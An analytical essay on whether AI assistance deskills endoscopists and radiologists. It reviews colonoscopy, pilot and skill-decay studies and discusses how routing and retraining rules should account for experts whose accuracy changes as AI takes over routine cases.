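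In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. After that, the AI was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction, to give endoscopists time to get used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

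They found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction of AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89). Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall.

A change in the patients is harder to rule out. The detection rate is the share of patients who have an adenoma multiplied by the share of those patients in whom the endoscopist finds one. If 40% of patients had an adenoma in both periods, endoscopists went from finding adenomas in 71% of these patients to finding them in 56%. But the detection rate would have fallen by about as much if endoscopists had kept finding adenomas in 71% of these patients and the share of patients with an adenoma had fallen from 40% to 32%,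 which would be a composition effect.

The patients changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers counted 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, and 795 in the first. The median age of the patients examined without AI fell from 62 to 59, and adenomas are found much more often in older people. But more of these patients were men, which should have raised detection. The researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, but the records give no reason for the colonoscopy in more than a third of cases. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, thinks some differences between the patients probably remain. In Science Media Centre Spain's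 *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the fall in detection.

In the second period, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, also below the 28.4% they had found before they had any AI. In an earlier trial, the same software appeared to raise detection by about a fifth, so if the endoscopists and their patients had not changed, detection with AI should have reached about 34%. Detection was therefore about a quarter lower than expected with AI and a fifth lower than expected without it. Paying less attention on days without AI would not explain the shortfall on days with it. Something probably affected both kinds of day, such as a change in the patients, more hurried work or a real loss of skill. This evidence is weak, though, because the fall from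 28.4% to 25.3% could be due to chance.

Another difficulty is that detection fell most where it had started highest. Rates calculated from the published counts fell from 39.7% to 27.6% and from 29.4% to 21.0% at the two centres that started highest, but only from 22.9% to 19.0% and from 21.7% to 20.9% at the other two. Similarly, the rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why the high scorers fell furthest, but it would explain the fall in the overall average only if the three months before the AI was introduced had been unusually good for the whole group.

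Even if the endoscopists did change, they may not have lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who are used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. They have no figures for how long each endoscopist spent inspecting the bowel, and a shorter search would lower detection without any loss of ability, as stopping early does in visual search. They also argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much over a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. For the same reason, their ability is unlikely to have decayed in that time, and a change in how carefully they looked is more likely.

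Whatever the cause, the drop in detection seems to have been in less dangerous growths. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, and the endoscopists found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate change.

### No clear change in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Before the study, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven between 100 and 1,000. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which they found a growth of at least 5 mm. Norway's national register uses this measure because it needs no laboratory result.

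Only the inexperienced endoscopists did better while they had the AI. They found growths in 31.9% of patients before the AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. The odds ratio for detection after the AI compared with before it was 1.03 (confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The experienced endoscopists went from 28.3% before the AI to 27.2% after it, an odds ratio of 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). Three of them found fewer growths than before and three found more.

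For the inexperienced group, this is weak evidence that skill lasted. By the third phase they had been in the study for almost two years on average, and the improvement normally expected over that time could have offset a loss from the AI. The share of patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom endoscopists found few growths, also fell from 26% to 15%, and the median patient age rose from 56 to 61. Both changes should have raised detection, but the model that produced the odds ratio of 1.03 adjusts only for differences between endoscopists, not between patients. Three of the seven endoscopists also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, including one who did only 14.

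The experienced group is a better test, because their patients changed less and they had less left to learn. Pedersen and colleagues found no loss, but their confidence interval includes an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%. That loss would be nearly as large as the Polish one.

### Whether the two results conflict

The confidence intervals for experienced endoscopists overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. A rough test of the difference between the two odds ratios, 0.69 and 0.93, gives a p-value of about 0.07. If the endoscopists in both studies had changed by the same amount, the results would differ by at least this much about one time in 14. The studies also use different measures, since the Polish rate counts adenomas of any size and the Norwegian rate leaves out growths under 5 mm. A tired or inattentive endoscopist may miss small growths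 first. The two results therefore suggest different conclusions but don't contradict each other.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest a further reason for the gap. When their unassisted work was measured, the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped using it. Both results could be right if relying on AI lowers detection only while people are still using it. In that case, endoscopists who stop using AI would recover their detection rate. Anyone whose AI fails without warning might still detect less, because an outage resembles a day without AI in Poland more than the third phase in Norway.

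A Japanese study counts against this explanation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed endoscopists for three years at a centre where half the examination rooms had AI. As in Poland, the endoscopists used it for only some patients. The researchers matched 2,356 colonoscopies with AI to 2,356 without it and plotted running totals of the endoscopists' successes and failures to track changes in their performance. Without AI, endoscopists who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those who had started with low rates showed no significant change. But as Pedersen and colleagues point out, ordinary experience gained over three years could hide a loss of skill. The analysis also left out three quarters of the centre's patients.

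The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out that, in the same Japanese data, endoscopists working without AI found significantly more large adenomas than those working with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. It makes a good argument that the result is too consistent to be chance, but the patients examined with and without AI may still have differed after matching. Either way, a detection rate that counts every patient with at least one adenoma can stay the same while the detection of dangerous growths changes.

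Trainees may even benefit from using AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all done without AI, the AI-trained endoscopists found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained group also spent longer inspecting the colon, though 38% of the inspection times are missing. Orzeszko and colleagues think that having to check the AI's frequent marks taught the trainees to look thoroughly.

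The study covers 6,000 patients, but for this purpose the sample is two groups of three people. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. If such rates have a standard deviation of about six points, two groups of three people will often differ by five points by chance. The trainees also had various mentors, which could produce the same gap.

| Study | Endoscopists | Unassisted work compared | Result without AI (95% interval) |
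|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | Before AI, and on days without it | 28.4% to 22.4%, odds ratio 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | Before AI, and after its removal | 28.3% to 27.2%, odds ratio 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 inexperienced | Before AI, and after its removal | 31.9% to 36.3%, odds ratio 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
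| Okumura and colleagues | One centre, no novices | Over three years, in rooms without AI | No decline |
| Orzeszko and colleagues | 3 trained with AI, 3 without | First 1,000 procedures after training | 35.5% against 30.3%, 5.3 points higher (2.9 to 7.6) |

All these studies tested AI assistance, so the endoscopists still examined every patient. In Poland and Japan, they also kept practising without AI in the same weeks. The studies therefore provide little evidence about what happens when people stop doing a kind of work. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. The size and duration of any effects from routing are even less certain.

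### When people really stop practising

The case closest to routing comes from accounting. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants whose software had done some of their routine tasks for more than a decade. When the software was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several of these tasks. As with routing, the software did the work itself instead of only advising. But the study covers one group of accountants, and they had to recall the steps of a procedure. Radiologists have to recognise what they see, and that skill may last longer without practice.

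*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 publications on how much trained people retain after a period without practice. They had lost practically nothing immediately after training, but after more than a year without practice, their average performance was 1.4 standard deviations lower. That would put the average person below about 92% of people who had just finished training. People lost more on mental tasks than on physical ones, more on tasks that demand accuracy than on those that demand speed, and more on artificial tasks than on natural ones.

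Reading mammograms is a mental task that demands accuracy, which suggests that skill fades faster, but it is also real work, which suggests that skill fades more slowly. More importantly, a radiologist whose routine cases go to AI still reads other mammograms, and what she learns from them may carry over to the routine ones. Results for people who stopped a task altogether, often soon after learning it, are therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast for a radiologist with 20 years' experience.

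Airline pilots are a better comparison in this respect, because they are experienced professionals who have handed over part of their work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

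Manual control can also decline. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. In their reply to letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite this study as a parallel to their own result, though they describe their work as hypothesis-generating.

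The two pilot studies don't agree closely about manual skills, perhaps because a precise measurement can show small deviations from a flight path that an examiner may still find acceptable. Long-haul and short-haul pilots also differ in ways other than practice. But if recent practice matters more than total experience, a long career will not fully protect a radiologist's skill on routine cases. The skills most at risk are probably those that depend on judgement and memory, such as recognising an unusual but harmless appearance, or noticing that an exam that looks normal doesn't fit the patient's history.

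Buist, Anderson and colleagues (2011), in *Influence of Annual Interpretive Volume on Screening Mammography Performance in the United States*, compared 120 radiologists who read different numbers of mammograms a year. Those who read the fewest raised the most false alarms, without finding more of the cancers. If low volume causes the extra false alarms, a radiologist who loses half her exams to AI may raise more of them because she is out of practice, on top of any caused by a lower threshold.

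However, this study compared different radiologists, not the same radiologists in busy and quiet years. Good readers may choose to read more, or busy practices may train their readers better. The low-volume radiologists also read an ordinary mix of exams, only fewer of them. A radiologist whose easy cases go to AI reads plenty of exams but few easy ones if her hospital keeps her volume up. Volume studies cannot show whether reading 9,000 difficult exams maintains her skill better or worse than reading 9,000 ordinary ones.

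### Beginners who never see easy cases

Hornsby and Love (2014) tested the value of easy cases directly in *Improved Classification of Mammograms Following Idealized Training*. They taught people with no medical training to tell normal mammograms from ones with a tumour. One group trained only on clear examples and the other on a representative range. The group trained on clear examples was more accurate when both were tested on mammograms of varying difficulty, but it had trouble with images very unlike those it had trained on.

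Hornsby and Love explain the advantage by proposing that people judge a new image by recalling a few similar ones, so a doubtful example with a misleading appearance can lead them astray. A trainee who learns only from the cases AI leaves to experts would remember many such examples. The experiment did not include a group trained only on hard mammograms, so it doesn't measure how badly such a trainee would do. It also tested beginners over a short time, whereas a training programme lasts for years. Still, the experiment is a good reason to worry more about trainees than about their seniors.

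Yao describes research by Beane, who found that the surgical robot let the expert at the console control the whole operation. Trainees were needed less and took part less, and the usual ways of learning surgery stopped working. Some trainees found other ways to practise, but the hospital had not planned for this. Like trainees in a hospital that routes its easy exams to AI, they lost practice because someone had reorganised the work, rather than because they chose to hand it to a machine.

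In most experiments on AI and learning, by contrast, people use the AI themselves. Lenharo reports a randomised trial at the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI users did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need when the AI is wrong. Yao summarises another study, in which access to ordinary ChatGPT raised school pupils' grades on mathematics practice by 48% but lowered their grades on exams taken without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints raised practice grades without lowering exam grades.

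Much of the difference seems to come from how people used the AI. In the trial with software engineers, those who asked the AI for explanations still learned, while those who let it write or repair the code learned far less. Yao also describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers. When junior lawyers who had been given AI later worked without it, they did as well on average as colleagues who had never had it. But more of them did either very well or very badly, as if AI had sped up learning for some and replaced it for others.

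Yao's own study covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, users whose practice looked more like AI-assisted work improved more slowly. Each standard deviation increase in this resemblance was associated with a gain about 18 rating points smaller, or roughly 6% of the average gain. Yao found no significant slowing among users who had also qualified for contests that prohibit AI. Yao inferred AI use from signs such as more problems solved at the first attempt, which talented or well-prepared programmers could also show, so the link between AI use and slower improvement is only suggestive.

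Routing is most like letting the AI write the code, since the AI handles the routine case from start to finish. But a software engineer can read the result and ask about it, whereas a trainee radiologist never sees a routed exam. The good results with hints and explanations, and the favourable result for AI-trained endoscopists, therefore support giving trainees AI advice on cases they still read, but give no reason to think that routing will help beginners.

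### What lost skill costs when the AI is down

An invented example shows how much the loss could matter. Suppose an AI is meant to settle 100,000 routine cases a year but is down 2% of the time, so 2,000 of them go to the experts. The experts got 2% of such cases wrong before routing, but they get 6% wrong after some years without practice.

| | Cases during outages | Error rate | Errors a year |
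|---|---|---|---|
| Skill intact | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |
| Skill reduced | 2,000 | 6% | 120 |

The loss of skill adds 80 errors a year. If the AI were withdrawn for good, the experts would get all 100,000 cases back, and the same loss would add 4,000 errors over a year. The actual number would be lower, because the experts would regain some of their skill by reading routine cases again.

The pattern of outages matters for the same reason. Suppose the experts' error rate falls steadily from 6% to 2% over the first 1,000 routine cases they read, then stays at 2%. If the AI is down for a single week and they read 2,000 cases, they make about 40 errors on the first 1,000 and 20 on the next, or 60 in all. If the 2,000 cases are spread over many short outages during the year, the experts' error rate may return to 6% before each one, bringing the total closer to 120. An operator who knows only that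 the AI works 98% of the time can't tell which pattern of outages occurred.

The kind of error depends on the field. Among the Norwegian exams with scores of 1 to 5, about 0.11% had a cancer detected at screening or within two years. Two thousand such exams would include about two cancers, so nearly all of the 120 errors would be false alarms. The main harm would be needless tests and worry. If the AI settles obvious positives instead, as on the website that deletes copies of banned posts, many of the extra errors could be misses.

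Some of the extra errors during an outage would have causes other than lost skill. An expert used to a routed list may apply the same lower threshold to routine cases and raise false alarms that practice would not prevent. She may also be rushed. If routine cases made up 55% of the original work, an outage would more than double the number of cases that reach the experts, and the operator may have cut expert staff when the scheme began.

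The rise from 2% to 6% is pessimistic compared with the colonoscopy studies. If lost skill explains the whole fall in detection in the Polish study, and 40% of patients had an adenoma, the share of these patients whom the endoscopists missed rose by about half, from 29% to 44%. The same proportional rise here would take the error rate to 3% and the number of errors to 60. The Norwegian estimates are compatible with no increase. But those endoscopists still examined every patient, and the Polish ones had used AI for only a few months, whereas the accountants who forgot routine tasks had not done them for more than ten years. An operator could reasonably plan for 60 errors in a scheme's first year and still need to allow for 120 or more after ten years.

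## Setting a routing rule for an expert who will change

Most deferral rules rest on one comparison. For a case x, let y be the true answer and m the answer the expert would give. The rule passes the case to the expert when

P(m = y | x) ≥ max over k of P(y = k | x)

The left side is the chance that the expert is right about this case. The right side is the AI's estimate of the chance that its best guess is right, which is the highest probability it assigns to any possible answer k. Mou and colleagues give this as the standard rule, and no other rule makes fewer errors if both sides are accurate.

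The left side depends on x and nothing else. The formula therefore assumes that a radiologist has the same chance of being right about a mammogram whether she reads it among 100 ordinary exams or among 100 that the AI found suspicious, and whether she last read a similar one yesterday or five years ago. Both her threshold and her skill could break that assumption. Writing r for the rule in force, the comparison becomes

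P_r(m = y | x) ≥ max over k of P(y = k | x)

This is circular, because the rule affects her accuracy and her accuracy determines the rule. An operator also can't decide each case separately, since sending her one group of cases may change her accuracy on another. The operator has to compare whole rules. For each rule, the operator adds the AI's expected correct answers on the cases it keeps to the expert's on the cases she would get, using the accuracy she would have under that rule.

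The formula also gives every error the same weight, which matters when a threshold moves. When prevalence rises to 1.52%, the ideal reader lowers her threshold, if a missed cancer is as bad as 30 false alarms. Per 1,000 exams, this reduces her misses from about 4.1 to 2.6 and raises her false alarms from about 30 to 59. The combined harm falls from the equivalent of 152 false alarms to 138, but her share of correct answers also falls, from 96.6% to 93.9%. A rule based on correct answers would take cases away from her because she had adjusted well. In screening, both sides of the comparison should therefore measure the expected harm from errors, with misses and false alarms weighted separately.

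### Three groups of 1,000 cases

An invented example shows how much the circularity can matter. For simplicity, all errors count equally, and the cases fall into three groups of 1,000. The expert's figures come from when she read every case.

| Group | AI correct | Expert correct | Standard rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 98.5% | 98% | AI keeps them |
| Middling | 91% | 93% | Expert gets them |
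| Hard | 70% | 80% | Expert gets them |

The rule should yield 985 + 930 + 800 = 2,715 correct answers. An expert reading all 3,000 cases would get 2,710 right, so routing seems to cut her reading by a third and slightly improve the results.

Suppose that the new case mix lowers her accuracy on middling cases to 89%. The total is then 985 + 890 + 800 = 2,675, which is 40 below the prediction and 35 below what she achieved without AI. If the AI had kept the middling cases as well, and she had stayed at 80% on the hard ones, the total would have been 2,695. The standard rule led to the worse allocation even though every figure it used was accurate when collected.

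A fall of four points is larger than the estimates for thresholds in screening suggest. A shift of 0.17 standard deviations, the rough forecast for the Norwegian cut-off, would raise a false-alarm rate of 3% to about 4.4%, lowering accuracy by less than one and a half points. But the expert's lead on middling cases is only two points, so any larger fall would make the AI the better choice for them. The hard cases are much safer to send to the expert, since her accuracy would have to fall ten points before the AI did better. Small leads are common near a routing rule's boundary, because the expert and the AI are about equally good on the cases there.

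### Retraining on the expert's new results

An operator who notices the shortfall will probably retrain the rule on recent records. In those records, the expert is 89% accurate on middling cases and the AI is 91% accurate, so the new rule sends middling cases to the AI. The expert now reads only hard cases, and this further change in her case mix may change her accuracy again.

If she stays at 80% on the hard cases, the process stops there, with 2,695 correct. Retraining has then taken the total from its highest, 2,710 when she read everything, to its lowest, 2,675, and back up to 2,695. An operator might still choose this last arrangement because she reads only a third of the cases, but the retraining was not based on a comparison of that saving with the 15 extra errors.

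In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. Their opening example is a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a model stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model, and they prove that a stable model need not be the best one. A rule that defers only the hard cases is stable in this sense.

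They also prove that repeated retraining settles if the data respond only mildly to changes in the model and the error measure is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point). If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. The guarantee does not cover the three-group example, which measures error by counting right and wrong answers, because that count is neither smooth nor bowl-shaped.

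In this example, retraining could keep moving the middling cases back and forth between the expert and the AI. Suppose positives are about as common among the hard cases as in the original caseload. Once the expert reads only hard cases, her threshold may drift back to where it started, and a spot check might again find her 93% accurate on middling cases. Retraining on that result would return those cases to her, the changed mix would shift her threshold, and her accuracy would fall to 89% again.

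The theory fits a loss of skill less well than it fits a moving threshold. Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given model produces the same data whenever it is deployed, but an expert in the tenth year of a routing scheme may have lost skills she had in the first. The review *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes later work on time-dependent effects, where retraining also settles under a similar limit on how strongly the data respond to the model. Nobody has measured how strongly experts respond to routing.

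Retraining the AI adds another feedback loop if the experts' answers are treated as correct. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, show that such a loop can make performance steadily better or steadily worse, and that a company without independently verified answers can't tell which is happening. They gave 1,408 people ten puzzles each, along with an AI's suggested solution, and asked them to pack the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. People often improved on the suggestion but sometimes submitted something worse, even though the two were easy to compare. From these results, Sühr and colleagues calculate that the loop would settle at about 92% of the best possible value.

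The participants had AI advice on every puzzle, so the 92% figure does not apply to routing, but the verification problem does. If a radiologist's recall threshold drops and the hospital trains its AI on her recalls, the AI will learn to flag more healthy women and will still agree closely with her. Biopsy results and later cancer diagnoses are safer training data than her decisions.

### No expert answers on routine cases

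The records at least showed the fall to 89%, because the expert was still reading middling cases. She no longer gives answers on routine cases, so if her accuracy on them has dropped from 98% to 94%, the records still show 98%.

An operator might discover the error only after the rule has misrouted cases. Suppose a hospital buys new scanners and the AI's accuracy on routine cases falls to 97%. The rule compares this with the expert's recorded 98% and sends all 1,000 cases to her. She gets 940 right, where the AI would have got 970. The system can then use her new answers to correct itself.

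Missing data also make retraining better at correcting overestimates of the expert than underestimates. If the rule overestimates her accuracy on a group of cases, it sends her those cases and her errors reveal the mistake. If it underestimates her accuracy, the AI keeps the cases, and she makes no new decisions that could correct the estimate. A chance underestimate can therefore move cases from the expert to the AI permanently.

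Suppose the expert has not changed and still gets 93% of middling cases right. The operator retrains the rule every month on the expert's latest 300 answers to such cases. Luck alone would put her below the AI's 91% in about one month in 13. The chance of at least one such month in a year is about 60%, and after the first one she gets no more middling cases, so she cannot show that it was a fluke. A longer record makes a fluke less likely, but also makes the rule slower to respond to real changes.

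The remedy is to send the expert some cases that the rule would have left with the AI. Mou and colleagues suggest doing so occasionally, because a system that seldom defers cannot detect when an expert has recovered. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its method. The method receives feedback only on whether the answer it used, from the AI or an expert, was right, so in a small share of cases it picks at random from all its available options.

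Those random choices include picking an answer without regard to the evidence, which no hospital could accept for a diagnosis. A hospital can instead randomize only who reads the case. It also needs to find out whether the expert was right, which takes time in screening. Mou and colleagues tested feedback delays of ten images, whereas a missed cancer may take two years to appear.

### A model with two long-run outcomes

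Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, offer the most explicit model of how falling skill and growing use of AI can feed each other. It describes a person who does many similar tasks and adjusts how many of them to hand to an AI. The person's skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, and p is the share of tasks handed over. Three other numbers stay fixed: the AI's skill θ_a, the rate Δ at which unused skill decays, and the speed κ at which the person's reliance on the AI adjusts. In the main version of the model, skill and reliance change as follows:

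rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θ_a)²]

In the first equation, doing tasks herself raises the person's skill, especially when she has more to learn, and handing tasks over lowers it. In the second, (1 − θ)² measures how badly she does alone and (1 − θ_a)² how badly the AI does, so she hands over more work when the AI is better than she is and less when it is worse. The factors in front of the brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

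If p never changed, skill would always settle at one level, (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp). When p responds to performance, nearly every starting point leads to one of two extremes, where the person either becomes fully skilled and stops using the AI, or hands everything over to it and falls to her minimum skill. Two people who start almost alike end up far apart if they start on opposite sides of the boundary between these outcomes.

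Suppose a person with skill 0.5 hands over 20% of her tasks, and Δ is 2. If the AI's skill is also 0.5, her boundary is one third. Her 20% is below that, so she keeps practising, overtakes the AI and gradually stops using it. If the AI's skill is 0.8, her boundary is at most one ninth. Her 20% is now above the boundary, and she ends up handing over everything.

Huang and Vishnoi prove that a more capable AI never shrinks the region that leads to low skill. A better AI outperforms the person for longer, and during that time she hands over more work and loses practice, so catching up becomes harder. The three-group example has the same feature. With the AI at 70% on hard cases, the expert would need to lose more than ten percentage points before a retrained rule sent those cases to the AI. If an update raised the AI to 78%, a loss of just over two points would be enough.

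Huang and Vishnoi describe how to estimate the model's numbers from records of repeated tasks, but they demonstrate the method only on made-up figures, so the model isn't based on real data. They also point out that nobody can estimate a person's skill from her ordinary work if she chooses which tasks to do without AI. Estimating her skill requires tasks picked at random and done without AI, so the problem of missing expert answers arises here too.

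Several of the model's assumptions make its outcomes more extreme than experts are likely to experience. In the model, anyone who never uses AI eventually becomes perfect, so the AI can't stay ahead of a person who keeps practising. Anyone who hands over everything falls to the minimum skill level, however long her career. Huang and Vishnoi tried other versions, including one with two skills and one in which people learn from the AI's output, and still found two outcomes. But in all of them the AI takes a share of similar tasks, whereas routing gives it the easy ones and leaves the expert plenty of practice on hard ones. The model also has no decision threshold.

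For routing, the model's most useful comparison is between a fixed p and one that adapts. A scheme that gives the AI a fixed share of the work resembles the fixed-p version, which has a single outcome in which skill declines to some level and stays there. Automatic retraining makes the share respond to the expert's results, and that response creates the second outcome. The model cannot predict how far skill would fall under a fixed share, because that depends on Δ. If the AI takes 55% of the work, skill settles at 0.29 when Δ is 2 and at 0.89 when Δ is 0.1, and nobody knows which value of Δ is closer for radiologists.

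### What drift-aware deferral methods cover

Newer deferral methods allow for changes in the expert. In Mou and colleagues' method, a neural network receives each case along with whether the expert was right on the last case deferred to her, and keeps a running memory of both.

In their main test, simulated experts sorted small photographs, and their accuracy rose and fell over 50 images as three real people's had. The method raised the combined accuracy of AI and expert by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points over a standard rule. Replaying those three people's actual answers gave similar gains, though the smallest could have been due to chance. In a test on chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues simulated a radiologist who tired over a working week, and exaggerated the decline to make the methods easier to tell apart.

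Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of decline in advance. Without any feedback on whether the expert had been right, the method lost at most 0.36 points. That helps with tiredness, which follows a similar course each day. With a new routing scheme, there is no earlier pattern to learn, so the method would have to depend on recent results. In a test where one expert's accuracy unexpectedly and temporarily dropped by 15 points, using recent results added 0.58 points.

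An expert's recent results can also mislead, because if the rule starts to defer harder cases, the expert will look worse even if their skill hasn't changed. The network receives the cases as input and might learn to allow for this, but the simulated experts were a poor test of that because they were as likely to be wrong about an easy image as about a hard one.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to treating the expert's accuracy as dependent on the routing rule. In its method, called FALCON, each case the expert reads adds one to her workload, and cases the AI settles add nothing. Her accuracy first rises as she warms up, then falls as she tires. The rule accounts for how each deferral will affect her, so it can save her for later cases. On a set of colon tissue images, FALCON's average accuracy across different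 divisions of the work was 84.1%, against 83.2% for the best competing method.

In FALCON, however, only the number of cases matters, not which ones the expert reads. Apart from the brief warm-up, reading fewer cases makes her more accurate, whereas the concern about disuse is that it would make her less accurate. Her workload also resets to zero after each run of 100 or 200 cases, so no effect can build up over months. An operator who used FALCON to plan a routing scheme would see the benefits of a lighter workload but not the possible harm to skill.

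FALCON could also treat a changed threshold as tiredness. To test it on a realistic decline, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues used an older study in which radiologists' detection of abnormal mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. They assumed that accuracy fell on every kind of case. But the radiologists may have adopted a stricter threshold for calling a mammogram abnormal, as English experts seem to do over a session, which would make them better at clearing healthy women.

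Neither method models a threshold that moves with prevalence or a skill that fades through disuse. Mou and colleagues' method could detect some effects of either as a change in how often the expert is right on the cases it still defers, but it could not identify the cause and would get no information about the cases the AI keeps. Dang and colleagues also let experts' reliability drift, but their proofs assume the whole course of the drift is fixed in advance, so the rule's own choices cannot cause it.

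### Choosing a rule

An operator who has no method for forecasting the expert's response can still test each candidate rule against a range of plausible responses. The table does this for the three groups, showing the total correct out of 3,000 if the expert's accuracy on hard cases is the same under both rules.

| Expert's accuracy after routing | Defer middling and hard | Defer hard only |
|---|---|---|
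| Unchanged | 2,715 | 2,695 |
| 89% on middling | 2,675 | 2,695 |
| 84% on hard | 2,755 | 2,735 |
| 89% on middling, 84% on hard | 2,715 | 2,735 |
| 76% on hard | 2,675 | 2,655 |

Which rule is better depends only on whether she stays above 91% accuracy on middling cases, so that is the figure to measure before choosing. Her accuracy on hard cases changes the totals a good deal, but not which rule is better. If nobody can measure her accuracy on middling cases, deferring only the hard cases could add 20 errors or avoid 20, and it halves the number of cases she reads. But it leaves her with no practice on two thirds of the cases, which matters if she is also the fallback.

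For mammography, the studies of professionals suggest trying threshold drops of 0.04 to 0.19 standard deviations at the Norwegian cut-off. With d′ at 2.5 and a starting sensitivity of 73%, radiologists would find between 9 and 40 more cancers among the remaining exams and raise between 120 and 680 more false alarms. Since some evidence points the other way, the operator should also try a shift of 0.19 towards strictness, which would miss about 45 more cancers, and should not start a scheme that is acceptable only if thresholds drop.

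Phasing the scheme in replaces some of these guesses with measurements. The Norwegian programme could begin by letting the AI clear a random half of the exams with scores of 1 to 5. Prevalence in the remaining caseload would rise from 0.69% to 0.95%, compared with 1.52% if the AI cleared all of them. In log odds, that is about two fifths of the full change. Radiologists would still read the other half of the low-scoring exams, so the programme could keep measuring how well they read them.

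A few months at this stage could be enough to detect a large threshold shift, but a small programme would see too few cancers in that time to measure sensitivity precisely. Skill may take years to fade, so those months would show little about it. The operator should also turn off automatic retraining during the trial and afterwards require new evidence on a group of cases before moving that group to the AI. Otherwise, the expert could permanently lose those cases because of one unlucky month.

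Lastly, the rule should account for the skill that the expert might lose through routing. Huang and Vishnoi add a penalty, λ, to every task that a person hands to the AI. In their model, this has the same effect as making the AI less capable and enlarges the region that leads to high skill. In a deferral rule, the AI would keep a case only if its chance of being right exceeded the expert's by more than λ. However, applying λ to a whole group may return more cases to the expert than she needs. In the example, a λ of half a percentage point would send all 1,000 routine cases back to her, though a fraction of them might be enough to keep her in practice.

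The operator can instead estimate how many errors the experts' skill prevents and how many cases to give them to maintain it. In the outage example, with 100,000 routine cases a year, disuse raised the experts' error rate from 2% to 6% and added 80 errors a year. A 5% chance each year that the hospital has to withdraw the AI for a full year would add up to 200 more errors a year on average, for a total of up to 280.

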